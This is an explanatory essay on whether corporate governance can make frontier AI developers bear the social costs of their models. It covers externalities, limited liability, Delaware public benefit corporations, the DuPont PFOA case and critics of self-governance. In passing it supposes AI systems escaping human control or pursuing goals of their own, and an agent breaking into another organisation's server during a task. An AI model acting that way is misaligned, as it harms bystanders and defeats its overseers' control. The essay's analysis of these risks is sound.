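# Can corporate governance contain the social costs of frontier AI development?

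## Background: company boards, their duties, and costs that fall on others

Corporate governance is the set of rules that determine who controls a company, what they may do with that control, and whom they answer to. These rules matter for artificial intelligence because a handful of companies, usually called frontier developers, train the most capable models. Their managers and boards decide how long to test a model, when to release it and who may use it. For this reason, *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026), a set of slides for a law conference in Hamburg, treats company law as a kind of AI law already in force.

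OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, both adopted unusual legal forms because their founders doubted that the profit motive alone would make a company careful enough about risks to everyone else (*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, Harvard Law Review, 2025). That doubt rests on an economic idea much older than AI.

### Costs that fall on outsiders

An externality is an uncompensated cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who are not party to it. Suppose a dye works on a river saves $100,000 a year by discharging its waste water untreated, and a fishery downstream loses $300,000 worth of fish as a result. The dye works' accounts show a gain, although the two businesses together are $200,000 worse off. This can happen even if nobody at the dye works means any harm, because the loss appears only in the fishery's accounts.

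Internalising the cost means making the dye works take it into account. A tax on the discharge, a court award to the fishery, or a law requiring a treatment plant would do this. The owners might also pay for treatment voluntarily because they care about the river. Unusual governance at AI companies relies mostly on this last approach. It is meant to make concern for outsiders part of the company's own aims, in case the tax or the lawsuit never comes.

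Frontier AI development can cause several kinds of external cost. The clearest is an accident, in which a system harms a bystander by doing something neither its maker nor its user wanted. For example, a lender's model may have learned racial bias from its training data and turn down applicants who never chose to deal with it. Harm to users is a borderline case, since a user is a party to the deal. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit filed in August 2025, the parents of a teenager who died by suicide allege that features of the GPT-4o model fostered psychological dependency. The teenager was a user, but his parents had agreed to nothing, so their loss is external under any definition.

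Customers can also use a model to harm other people. The Harvard chapter lists terrorism, disinformation and oppression among the possible uses. The Hamburg slides describe a specific case. In June 2025 OpenAI's systems flagged an account for planning gun violence, and a safety team urged the company to notify the authorities. OpenAI's leadership deactivated the account instead, because the case did not meet the company's internal threshold of a "credible and imminent" threat. The account's owner later carried out the February 2026 shooting at Tumbler Ridge, in Canada, and seven lawsuits followed. However the courts rule, a private company was deciding how much weight to give the safety of people it had no dealings with.

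AI models can damage other organisations' computers even when no customer intends harm. Developers now build agents, which are models that run commands and use networks on their own to complete a task. If an agent breaks into another organisation's server while working on a task, that organisation pays for the repairs and the lost data. This can happen during the developer's own tests, before the agent has any customers.

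Disruption of work is a less clear-cut case. A clerk whose employer buys an AI system had no part in the sale but may lose their livelihood because of it. Economists usually distinguish this kind of loss, which reaches people through wages and prices, from harms like the poisoned river, and call it a pecuniary externality. The employer or its customers may gain what the clerk loses, so society as a whole need not be poorer. But the clerk is still poorer, and the public pays for much of the retraining and unemployment support.

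The last of these external costs is catastrophic loss. Some researchers fear that an AI system far more capable than people would pursue its instructions without regard for other human values, or acquire goals of its own, and that its makers could not stop it. No such event has occurred, and informed people disagree widely about how likely one is. AI companies do not dismiss the risk. Anthropic has warned that its technology could one day cure cancer or kill up to 8 billion people, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed misuse, economic disruption and loss of control among the risks, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. In the same message he mentioned faster medical research, and much of the benefit from that would also go to people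 who never paid Anthropic. Externalities include benefits as well as costs, so a developer that ignores them may do too little that helps others as well as too much that harms them.

### Who controls an ordinary company

Shareholders of an ordinary US company elect its board of directors, usually with one vote per share. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and it approves the largest decisions. Shareholders do not run the business and generally cannot order the board to make a particular decision, but they can vote directors out, sue them or sell their shares. Most large US companies now elect every director each year, and KSL noted that this makes boards more responsive to shareholders on matters such as pay and strategy. Employees, customers and outsiders such as a downstream fishery have no vote, however much they stand to lose from the company's decisions.

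Many technology companies have dual-class stock instead of one vote per share. They sell ordinary shares to the public, while the founders keep a second class with extra votes. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to figures compiled by the finance professor Jay Ritter (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Across all industries, 41% of companies that went public that year did, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades.

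A founder with most of the votes can disregard the other shareholders, who sometimes lose their remaining remedies too. Texas law lets SpaceX, the rocket company that now also owns the AI developer xAI, block lawsuits by shareholders who together hold less than 3% of the stock, and the company also requires investors to go to arbitration and forgo class actions, according to Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company*. These arrangements move power from many investors to the founder without giving outsiders a voice, so the effect on everyone else depends on what the founder wants.

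### What directors owe, and to whom

The law of the state where a company is incorporated governs relations between its shareholders and its board, wherever the company does business. More large US companies incorporate in Delaware than in any other state, and OpenAI's for-profit company and Anthropic are both incorporated there, so Delaware court rulings are especially important.

Directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations of care and loyalty, to the company and to those for whom they run it. Care means informing themselves properly before they decide. Loyalty means acting in good faith and putting the company's interests ahead of their own. Delaware courts have derived a duty of oversight from the duty of loyalty. It requires a board to make a good-faith effort to monitor the risks most critical to the business. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court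 allowed a suit to proceed against the directors of an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The plaintiff alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety.

The plaintiff in that case was a shareholder, who sued over the company's losses from the outbreak. People injured by the ice cream had to seek damages under other law, chiefly tort law. Fiduciary duty usually protects outsiders only when harm to them also harms the company.

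Such rebounds may be growing. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive design that had harmed a teenage user, and set damages of $4.2 million against Meta and $1.8 million against YouTube. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* infers that verdicts like this make consumer safety a critical risk that boards must now monitor. That is plausible, but the jury was deciding what the two companies owed a user and did not address their directors' duties. The damages are also trivial for companies this large, unless many more claims follow. And a board that must monitor a risk can still decide what to do about it.

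Under the business judgment rule, courts do not second-guess a decision that directors made with care and without a conflict of interest. Suppose a board postpones a new model by three months for further testing and forgoes $1 billion in sales. A shareholder who sues over the lost money will almost certainly fail, provided the directors informed themselves, had no personal stake and honestly believed that the delay served the company. A board that studied the same evidence and released the model at once would have the same protection. The rule does not protect a knowing decision to break the law.

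Under the usual reading of Delaware law, directors must use this freedom to promote the value of the shareholders' investment. The court applied that reading in *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a dispute over the classified-advertising site Craigslist. The two men who controlled the site had adopted a takeover defence to preserve its character as a community service that made little effort to earn money. The judge struck the defence down, reasoning that because they had chosen to run a for-profit corporation, they could not openly set aside the financial interests of their fellow shareholder. Directors may not declare that the shareholders' return comes second, but they may still treat employees well or pay for safety research if they can connect the expense to the company's long-run value. Under the business judgment rule, a loose connection is normally enough. Delaware offers a separate form,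 the public benefit corporation, to founders who want directors to weigh other interests as well.

Scholars dispute how strict the shareholder rule is. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains that the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales think boards overestimate how strict it is. If they do, the effect is much the same as under a stricter rule, because directors act on the duty they believe they have.

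Limited liability means that shareholders can lose what they put into a company and, with rare exceptions, no more. It lets strangers pool money in a business without risking their homes, and modern stock markets would be hard to imagine without it. It also limits how much shareholders, who elect the board, can lose in a disaster. If a company worth $10 billion causes $50 billion of damage, its shareholders lose their $10 billion. Unless the company carried insurance, the other $40 billion stays with the victims or falls to the taxpayer.

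### The old dispute about social costs

The best-known defence of leaving such matters to the law is a 1970 *New York Times* essay by the economist Milton Friedman, which argued that the social responsibility of business is to increase its profits. In Friedman's view, an executive works for the company's owners, so one who cuts pollution by more than the law requires and more than the company's interest justifies is spending their money on a cause of his choosing. In effect, he is taxing them and deciding how to spend the proceeds, without having been elected to do either. Friedman did not deny that companies impose costs on others, and he expected them to obey the law and ordinary ethical custom. He left the remedy to governments, which answer to voters and can tax or ban pollution. His argument therefore assumes that legislatures can foresee the harm and act on it.

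Stakeholder theorists want the board itself to weigh the interests of employees, customers, neighbours and others whom the company affects. In 1932, the law professor E. Merrick Dodd argued in the *Harvard Law Review* that managers had obligations to the public as well as to shareholders. Adolf Berle replied that if the law released managers from their duty to shareholders, they might answer to nobody, which remains the most serious worry about the stakeholder view. Support for the view peaked in 2019, when the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large US companies, endorsed it in a statement on the purpose of the corporation. The statement gave stakeholders no vote or right to sue, and many companies retreated from their promises after a political backlash.

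Hart and Zingales took a position between these two views in a 2017 paper. They kept shareholders in charge, but argued that shareholders may dislike pollution as much as anyone, so managers should serve their welfare and not only the share price. Against Friedman, they argued that governments cannot regulate every externality perfectly, and that the harm is often hard to separate from the business that causes it. Leaving coal unburned costs less than cleaning the air afterwards, so the company is sometimes better placed to prevent the damage than anyone else is to repair it. The second point applies with some force to AI, because once a company has published a dangerous model for anyone to download, no later payment can retrieve the copies.

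### The main frontier developers

The companies at the frontier do not share one legal form. The table gives the position in late 2026.

| Developer | Legal form | Who holds voting control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation (OpenAI Group PBC) under a nonprofit parent; not yet listed on a stock exchange | The nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints all the directors |
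| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation; on Nasdaq since November 19, 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven directors; the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the vote on most other matters |
| Google | Part of Alphabet, an ordinary listed corporation | The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, through shares with extra votes |
| Meta | Ordinary listed corporation | The founder, Mark Zuckerberg, through shares with extra votes |
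| Microsoft | Ordinary listed corporation | No controlling holder; many investors with one vote per share |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, an ordinary listed corporation | Elon Musk, who had about 85% of SpaceX's votes shortly before it went public in June 2026 |

The entry for Anthropic uses its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to sell shares to the public, and the number of directors given in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). OpenAI may also go public. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that he thought the company would be ready to do so in 2027, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (2026). xAI was a public benefit corporation for about a year before it became an ordinary corporation.

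The shareholders with the most voting power in a company do not always have the largest financial stake. When OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation held 26% of the for-profit company's equity and Microsoft held roughly 27%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Only the Foundation appoints directors, though its financial interest is also large. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) gives the value of its interests in the company at the end of 2025. Anthropic's trust elects most of the board through a share that carries no claim on profits. At Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, the people with the most votes are also among those who gain most when the share price rises.

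## Why developers bear too little of the cost, and the argument that governance cannot correct it

Limited liability caps what shareholders can lose, and the company itself cannot pay out more than it owns. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed how that second limit changes behaviour before an accident. A party is judgment-proof if it could not pay in full what a court might order it to pay. Someone with $30,000 will treat a possible judgment of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because either would take everything, so the other $70,000 of harm gives them no additional reason to be careful.

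Shavell concluded that people may take up risky activities they would avoid if they had to pay for all the harm, and may then take too little care. He gave the example of an electricity company with assets of $100 million that is considering a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses. The company may build a plant that is not worth the risk, and then spend too little on making it safe.

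### What society counts and what the company counts

Shavell's model needs only a few quantities. Let x be the level of precaution, c(x) its cost, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level, and H the size of the harm. More precaution costs more and makes the accident less likely. Society as a whole wants to minimise

c(x) + p(x)H

which is the cost of precaution plus the expected harm. This sum is lowest when one more dollar of precaution would reduce the expected harm by exactly one dollar.

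Now let A be the most that claimants could collect from the company. It will pay either H or A, whichever is smaller, so it minimises

c(x) + p(x)min(H, A)

If A is at least as large as H, the two sums are equal and the threat of liability makes the company as careful as society would like. If A is smaller, the company spends too little on precaution.

The unusual governance of some AI companies amounts to an attempt to add another term, which is not in Shavell's paper. Write λ (lambda) for the weight that a company gives to harm it will never have to pay for. The company then minimises

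c(x) + p(x)[min(H, A) + λ(H − min(H, A))]

The company ignores the harm it does not pay for if λ is 0, and makes the choice society would make if λ is 1, because it then counts strangers' losses as its own. This weight might come from the founders' consciences, a clause in the company's charter, or a board that outsiders appoint.

An invented example shows how large λ has to be. A developer is about to release a model that has a 2% chance of causing $1,000 billion of harm. Spending another $2 billion on safety work would cut the chance to 1%. Claimants could collect at most $100 billion.

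| $ billion | Without the safety work | With the safety work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of the safety work | 0 | 2 |
| Expected harm to everyone | 20 | 10 |
| Society's total | 20 | 12 |
| Developer's expected payment to claimants | 2 | 1 |
| Developer's total, with λ at 0 | 2 | 3 |

The safety work costs $2 billion and reduces society's expected harm by $10 billion. The developer would have paid for only $1 billion of that harm, so it declines the work if it counts only its own losses. If it also gives a weight of λ to each dollar of the other $9 billion, its gain is 1 + 9λ billion dollars, which equals the cost when λ is 1/9. Directors would therefore approve the work if they counted a dollar of other people's losses as more than about 11 cents of the company's own.

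For a given decision, governance contains an externality if it raises λ enough for the company to take a worthwhile precaution that it would otherwise refuse. The λ required depends on how much the precaution costs. If the same safety work cost $5 billion, λ would have to reach 4/9, and at $10 billion it would have to reach 1.

Governance that is strong enough to make a developer do safety work can still be too weak to make it cancel a release. Suppose the developer's profit is the model's only benefit. Even with the safety work, releasing the model costs society an expected $12 billion, so the release is worthwhile for society only if the profit is larger than that. A developer with λ at 0 would skip the work and release the model for any profit above $2 billion. With λ at 1/9, it would do the work but still release the model for any profit above $4 billion. The threshold reaches $12 billion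 only when λ is 1.

The $100 billion in the example is not the developer's stock-market value, which may be far higher. Anthropic's market value passed $2 trillion on its first day of trading. But much of a developer's market value reflects profits investors expect in later years, and after a disaster it would shrink before claimants could collect.

### Fault and insurance

The table assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under the negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the court considers due. Shavell showed that this rule gives a company with limited assets a stronger incentive to be careful, because a company that takes due care owes nothing even if an accident happens. If courts treated the safety work in the example as due care, doing it would save the developer the full $2 billion of expected payments, which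 just covers the cost of the work. But courts would have to know which safety work was worth doing, which will often be hard for a technology that changes every few months.

A company with too few assets also has little reason to insure itself. If the person with $30,000 bought cover for the full $100,000, 70% of his premium would pay for losses he would never have borne. For the developer in the example, the share would be 90%. Legislators can require insurance or a minimum level of assets. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005) analyses both remedies. Compulsory insurance works best when the insurer can observe how careful the company is and set the premium accordingly.

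### DuPont's decision in 1984

A company can escape most of the cost of the harm it does even if it has plenty of money. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2026) studied how this happened at the chemical company DuPont, using thousands of internal documents that came out in lawsuits.

From 1951 to 2013, DuPont used the chemical PFOA to make the non-stick coating Teflon, and released it into the air, soil and water around a plant in West Virginia. By the early 1980s its scientists knew that PFOA was toxic, did not break down in the environment and built up in human blood. The company monitored the babies of seven women who had worked with the chemical, and two were born with eye and nostril defects. DuPont moved its female workers out of the unit but did not tell the authorities or the people living nearby.

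In 1984 the company found PFOA in local drinking water. Its executives met that May to choose between giving up the chemical, incinerating the waste, and carrying on as before. They understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to stop using PFOA, but the company carried on and more than doubled production.

Shapira and Zingales estimated what each option was worth in 1984 dollars:

- The profits from using PFOA until 2013 came to about $1.1 billion.
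- An incinerator would have cost $18.8 million, based on the company's own estimate of $1 million to build it and $1 million a year to run it.
- The harm to health came to at least $369 million. This figure covers only six diseases among the 70,000 people in the nearest water districts, and leaves out all damage to the environment.

Society would plainly have been better off with the incinerator. Whether DuPont's shareholders would have been better off depended on what the company would eventually have to pay. Fines and settlements between 1997 and 2017 totaled more than $1.1 billion, but the largest, for $670 million, came 33 years after the meeting. Discounted to 1984 at that year's interest rates, the total was worth only about $100 million. Spending about $19 million to avoid a $100 million penalty pays only if the chance of being caught is higher than 19%.

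The documents do not show what chance the executives assumed. Shapira and Zingales think it was below 19%, because DuPont's liability depended on several pieces of luck. The farmers who first sued found, through a family connection, a lawyer who had spent his career defending chemical companies and knew how to search their files. DuPont's own lawyers had written candid emails without realising that the other side could obtain them. West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people to claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. The plaintiffs' lawyers spent their settlement money on a health study of 65,000 people, which linked PFOA to the six diseases. If each of these four events had an independent 50% chance, all four would occur about 6% of the time.

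That calculation shows only that this route to liability was unlikely. The company could also have been caught in other ways, such as by a whistleblower or a more curious regulator, so the chance of being caught was higher than the chance of these four events. Whether it was higher than 19% is a matter of judgement, and Shapira and Zingales say only that polluting "may very well have been" the best decision for shareholders. They also acknowledge that a single case cannot show how common such decisions are, and that the documents contain no clear evidence of a conscious decision to hurt anyone.

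The case also shows that the executives would have needed little concern for outsiders to justify building the incinerator. Suppose they expected to pay nothing for the harm, and that the incinerator would have prevented all of it. Under the model above, they should still have built it if they gave their neighbours' health just over 5% of the weight they gave the company's money, since 5.1% of the $369 million harm equals the incinerator's $18.8 million cost. DuPont scored well on measures of corporate governance at the time, and commentators called its board one of the most distinguished in the country. But most of its directors belonged to a bonus plan that grew with the company's earnings, and nobody at the 1984 meeting had the job of representing the town.

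Lawsuits, regulation and reputation also failed as outside checks. The threat of lawsuits was too distant to matter much. The main federal law on toxic chemicals, which DuPont had helped to shape, presumed that substances already in use in 1976 were safe and left it to companies to report evidence of substantial risk, which gave them a reason not to look for it. When DuPont's scientists asked in 1991 for money to study the effects of exposure, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". The threat to reputations did little either. By the time the news came out, the executives of the 1980s had died or retired, or the press did not mention them. Shapira and Zingales conclude that fear for one's reputation deters harm that is immediate, concentrated and certain, but not harm that is delayed, dispersed and only probable.

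AI harms include both kinds. An agent that shut down a hospital's computers would attract attention the same day, while a model that slightly skewed millions of lending decisions might go unnoticed for years.

Both possibilities change the numbers in the invented example. If the developer expected courts to hold it liable only half of the time, its saving from the safety work would fall to $0.5 billion, and the λ needed would rise from 0.11 to about 0.16. Lost business would lower the λ needed. If the disaster would also destroy $100 billion of future profits that no claimant could have collected, the safety work would save the developer another $1 billion in expectation. The developer would then break even on the work even if it gave no weight to outsiders.

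### The argument that governance cannot close the gap

Several legal scholars doubt that an AI company's own governance can keep λ high enough. They have made the case in pieces, which fit together as five premises:

1. The gap between the harm a frontier developer could cause and the amount it would pay is very large. The profits from taking the risk are large too, so the temptation is strong and lasting.
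2. A statement of purpose in a company's charter allows directors to protect outsiders but does not compel them to. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that a public benefit corporation gives the people it affects no right to sue and adds little to the freedom that directors already have under the business judgment rule.
3. A guardian of the mission is either removable or unaccountable. If investors or founders can dissolve it, it has reason to give way when a decision would cost them a great deal. If nobody can, then nobody can correct it when it is careless or wrong.
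4. The people whom the company cannot do without want it to make money. Researchers hold shares, and so do the firms that supply computing power. The Harvard chapter calls them superstakeholders, and they can threaten to leave.
5. Rivals will do what a restrained company refuses to do. Engineers who think the dangers exaggerated can join a less careful company, and investors who agree with them can fund it.

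The conclusion is that a company's own governance will not contain the externality for long.

The premises about charters and guardians imply that no legal rule holds λ above zero. The premise about staff and suppliers implies that a λ that starts high will fall. The premise about rivals does not depend on λ, because even a company with a λ of 1 would leave the world little safer if a competitor released the same model a month later.

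According to Anthropic's legal advisers, the agreement behind the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust allows the company and large, long-standing groups of shareholders to sue the trustees. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* notes that shareholders might sue trustees who damaged the business, but would be unlikely to sue trustees who let the company take a profitable risk.

### How far the critics go

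The law professor Roberto Tallarita was the first to apply the idea of amoral drift to AI companies, in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*, a December 2023 essay in the *Harvard Business Review*. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman, days after the board dismissed him. Many employees had threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft.

Tallarita concluded from this episode that controlling a board matters little if the company's talent can be "acquired and redeployed" elsewhere, according to law professor Matteo Gatti's 2024 review of the essay in the online journal Jotwell. By hiring Altman and his team, Microsoft would in effect have bought OpenAI without paying its shareholders. Tallarita added that even a perfectly drafted ban on chasing profit would not help, because investors would put their money into companies with looser rules.

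Tallarita's main objection concerns catastrophic risk, and it would apply even if nobody cared about profit. No contract can foresee every event, so corporate law gives someone, usually the board, the right to decide what happens when the contract is silent. That right is useful only while the board's decisions have an effect, and even a board with excellent motives could not switch off an AI system that had escaped human control. Tallarita therefore wants governments to use the kind of controls they apply to nuclear weapons and dangerous pathogens.

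But he did not say that drift is certain. He wrote that a "waterproof solution" may be possible, although nobody had yet designed one, and that good governance can help "in the transitional phase" before governments act, as Board Agenda, a magazine for company directors, reported. He also advised companies to look for ways to make safety profitable. In the invented example, the developer would do the safety work even with λ at 0 if it found customers who would pay at least $1 billion more for the safer model. He wanted boards to include more directors who see the risks differently from the people building the technology, and suspected that the board that dismissed Altman had too many AI experts.

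Gatti extended the point to all companies. Boards have wide freedom, and they mostly use it to make money for investors, because managers' pay, the capital markets and the threat of a takeover all push them that way. They face no comparable pressure to pursue a social goal. He concluded that a company would have to write specific social duties into its contracts, and worried that the lawyers drafting those contracts work for managers and investors.

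*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* takes a harder line than Tallarita, but not consistently. Its introduction says that governance tools "have failed, and will continue to fail" to prevent drift at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. A few lines later it says that the two companies will "likely" drift, and its conclusion says only that drift "may still be inevitable". The weaker wording fits the evidence better, because the chapter relies mostly on the Altman episode and admits to speculating about why the board gave in. It also predates OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring and Anthropic's stock-market listing. The chapter discusses possible fixes, such as tying employees' share awards to safety targets, but argues that any fix inside a company still depends on people who want it to work. It concludes that citizens who believe the danger is serious should not leave the problem to private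 arrangements.

Carter (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a note in the *Brooklyn Law Review*, calls existing governance structures "fundamentally inadequate" for AI, including Anthropic's trust and public benefit form. He argues that boards cannot hold managers to account, that the need for huge sums of capital gives too much power to whoever provides it, and that companies cannot enforce their own safety promises when money is at stake. He still looks to governance for a remedy, but rejects the kind that a company chooses for itself and can later abandon. He would instead have Delaware create a compulsory legal form for AI companies, with a second board to oversee the technology and stages that a system must pass before development continues.

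## The public benefit corporation: what the law requires and who can enforce it

The critics assume that a charter allows but does not require directors to protect outsiders. For OpenAI and Anthropic, whether that is true depends on sections 361 to 368 of Delaware's corporation statute, which govern public benefit corporations (PBCs). Delaware adopted these sections in 2013, three years after Maryland became the first state to create a corporate form of this kind. More than 40 states now have a version of it.

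### What the statute requires

A PBC is a for-profit corporation governed by ordinary Delaware company law except where the PBC provisions change it. Its charter must name at least one specific public benefit. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* defines this as a positive effect, or a "reduction of negative effects", on people, communities or interests other than stockholders in their capacity as stockholders, so reducing an externality qualifies. The definition sets no minimum size for the benefit, and the company chooses the wording. Anthropic's charter states its purpose as "to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity", according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic’s massive IPO is a stress test for public benefit corporations*.

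Section 365 requires the directors to run the company in a way that balances three things:

- the stockholders' financial interests
- the best interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct
- the specific public benefit named in the charter

The second item would cover the fishery downstream of the dye works even if the charter never mentioned rivers. But the statute does not rank the three items or give a method for comparing them. In the model above, directors must give outsiders some weight, so λ must be greater than zero, but the statute does not specify how large it must be.

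At least once every two years, the company must send its stockholders a statement on how well it has promoted the public benefit and the interests of those it affects. The statement must include the objectives the board has set, the standards the board has chosen for measuring progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of the results. The statute does not require an outside audit or publication, though the company's charter or bylaws may. A listed company effectively publishes the statement by sending it to all its stockholders, but an unlisted one such as OpenAI can try to keep it among its investors.

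A company becomes or stops being a public benefit corporation by amending its charter. As Dammann (2024) explains in *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*, the law first required the approval of 90% of the outstanding shares to become one, then two-thirds from 2015, and since 2020 only a simple majority. Leaving takes a board resolution and the same simple majority, unless the charter requires a larger one. Dammann does not think the board's consent is much of an obstacle, because shareholders who want to leave can elect directors who agree with them. A founder with most of the votes can block the change or get it approved.

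Only stockholders may sue to enforce the balancing duty, and Section 367 requires them to hold, alone or together, at least 2% of the outstanding shares. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, $2 million worth of shares is enough when that is less than 2%. The previous version, the Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019), mentioned only suits brought on the company's behalf, so a small stockholder could argue that the minimum did not apply to other types of suit. The present text covers every type.

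The ownership threshold for suing is much easier to meet at Anthropic than at OpenAI. When Anthropic's market value stood at $2 trillion, the $2 million threshold was one millionth of the company. OpenAI is not listed, so the 2% rule applies. *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy* (Chen and Mezzanotti, 2026) gives OpenAI's valuation in June 2026 as $840 billion, and 2% of that is almost $17 billion. The OpenAI Foundation and Microsoft each hold far more than this, but few other investors could sue without joining with other shareholders. If OpenAI goes public, its threshold will drop to $2 million.

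### A release decision in court

Suppose the invented developer from the earlier example is a listed Delaware PBC whose charter commits it to developing AI for the benefit of humanity. Its safety team gives the board the risk estimate from that example and asks for the $2 billion of further safety work. The directors read the memo, question the team's head for an hour, and hear from other managers, who think the estimate is far too high and expect a rival to launch within weeks. The board rejects the work and releases the model, which sells very well.

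A stockholder with $3 million of shares thinks this breached the balancing duty. She has enough shares to sue. Her suit would normally be derivative, meaning she would sue on behalf of the company and any damages would go to the company rather than to her. To bring a derivative suit, she must have owned shares when the board made its decision. She must also ask the board to bring the claim itself, or persuade the court that asking would be pointless.

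Under section 365(b), a director's balancing decision satisfies his duties if it is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". To win, she must then show that the decision fails at least one of these tests.

The safety team's memo proves that the directors knew the objections, which makes it harder for the plaintiff to argue that they were uninformed. She would have a better case if managers had kept the memo from the board.

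She could also argue that the directors had a personal interest in the launch. But under section 365(c), owning the company's stock does not by itself create a conflict of interest in a balancing decision, unless it would do so in an ordinary corporation. A director whose shares gained $50 million on the day of the launch could still count as disinterested. A director who also owned, for example, a supplier that profited greatly from the launch would be in a different position.

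The remaining test is sound judgment. If the court accepted all the safety team's numbers, turning down the work would look like a bad decision, because the work would have prevented expected harm worth five times its cost. But the directors need only show that a sensible person could have doubted those numbers or thought that the model's benefits justified the risk. That is easy to show when the feared event has never happened. Dammann describes the test as a generously worded replacement for the business judgment rule's good faith requirement, and considers the overall level of protection very similar to that rule's.

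Even if the stockholder can show that the directors never opened the memo, she is unlikely to recover any money from them. Delaware allows a company's charter to excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness (exculpation), but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under Section 365(c), a failure to balance by a director without a conflict of interest does not count as disloyalty or bad faith for this purpose, unless the charter provides otherwise. The stockholder may also have no loss to claim. Dammann points out that neglecting a public benefit often costs stockholders nothing. In this example, it made them richer.

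Exculpation removes only liability for money damages, so a court could still order the company to stop. But the stockholder would have to learn of the decision in time, and the statement the company must send her every two years would probably arrive months after the launch. The court could then order the company to withdraw a model that customers use through the company's own servers, but an order would achieve little if the company had published the model for anyone to download.

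If the model causes the disaster and a stranger loses his business, he has no claim against the directors for failing to balance his interests against profit. Under section 365(b), directors owe no duty to a person merely because the company's conduct affects him or because he would gain from the public benefit. In Dammann's example, a PBC's charter promises to support economic development in a particular city, but the city cannot sue if the company does nothing for it. The stranger can still sue the company under tort law, but PBC status does not raise the limit on what the company can pay.

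An advocacy group could get around part of this by buying $2 million of shares in a listed PBC before the board makes a decision the group wants to challenge. The group would then have the right to sue but would face the same tests as the stockholder in the example.

The duty of oversight applies to PBCs too, so the board would have less protection if it had no system for monitoring the dangers of its models. The safety team and its memo are evidence that this board had one.

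OpenAI's directors work under a stricter rule than the statute's. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, the company agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that its directors would consider only the mission when making safety and security decisions. If the release in the example counted as such a decision, OpenAI's board could not approve it for the profit, although section 365 would let another PBC's board weigh that profit.

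### How PBCs have behaved so far

This account of the lawsuit relies mostly on the wording of the statute. *The Future or Fancy?* (Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon, 2021) named the lack of court rulings on directors' duties as one of the main obstacles to wider use of the public benefit corporation. A judge might read the balancing duty more strictly than its text suggests, for instance by refusing to protect a board that never considered outsiders.

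PBCs are common among small private companies and rare on the stock market. Chen and Mezzanotti counted 5,588 PBCs registered as corporations in Delaware by the end of 2024, about 1% of all corporations formed there since 2013. New registrations peaked at roughly 700 in 2020 and fell to about 400 in 2023. The Grunin Center's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law, 2025–2026* (2026) found no public list for Delaware, but confirmed close to 7,000 benefit corporations from public records outside Delaware, most of them in Colorado and New York. In November 2026, fewer than two dozen PBCs traded on stock exchanges, according to HeadTopics.

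It is hard to check whether companies comply with the reporting duty, because Delaware does not collect the statements or require companies to publish them. The law professor J. Haskell Murray studied early benefit reports from several states in 2015 and, as Dammann notes, called for stricter requirements.

Dammann studied all 19 PBCs that had traded on a stock exchange by the end of 2023, excluding one shell company that had not yet bought a business. He wanted to know whether their charters made up for the statute's weaknesses, and compared 17 of the companies with 340 ordinary Delaware corporations of similar size that had been public for as long.

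| Feature | Listed PBCs that had it |
| --- | --- |
| A supermajority vote to drop PBC status or change the stated benefit | 4 of 19 |
| Dual-class shares | 9 of 19 |
| Certification by B Lab, a nonprofit that rates companies' social and environmental record | 12 of 19 |
| At least one of these three | 16 of 19 |
| A charter provision making it easier for shareholders to sue over the public benefit | 0 of 19 |

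Of the 15 companies that did not use a supermajority vote to protect their PBC status, 13 used one to protect other parts of their charters, so unfamiliarity with such votes cannot explain why so few protected their PBC status this way. All 17 PBCs in the comparison had a waiver of directors' liability, as did all 340 ordinary corporations. The PBCs shielded their boards from shareholder pressure no more than the ordinary corporations did.

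Dammann is fairly optimistic about these results. He thinks PBCs are still experimenting, and found that those whose law firms had more experience with listed PBCs were more likely to have protective charter provisions. He also takes the 16 out of 19 as evidence against the fear that companies use the form only for show. That seems generous, because dual-class shares protect the mission only while the founders believe in it, and B Lab's certificate describes a company's past conduct, as Dammann acknowledges. The supermajority vote requirement is the only one of these protections that binds people who have changed their minds, and only four companies had one.

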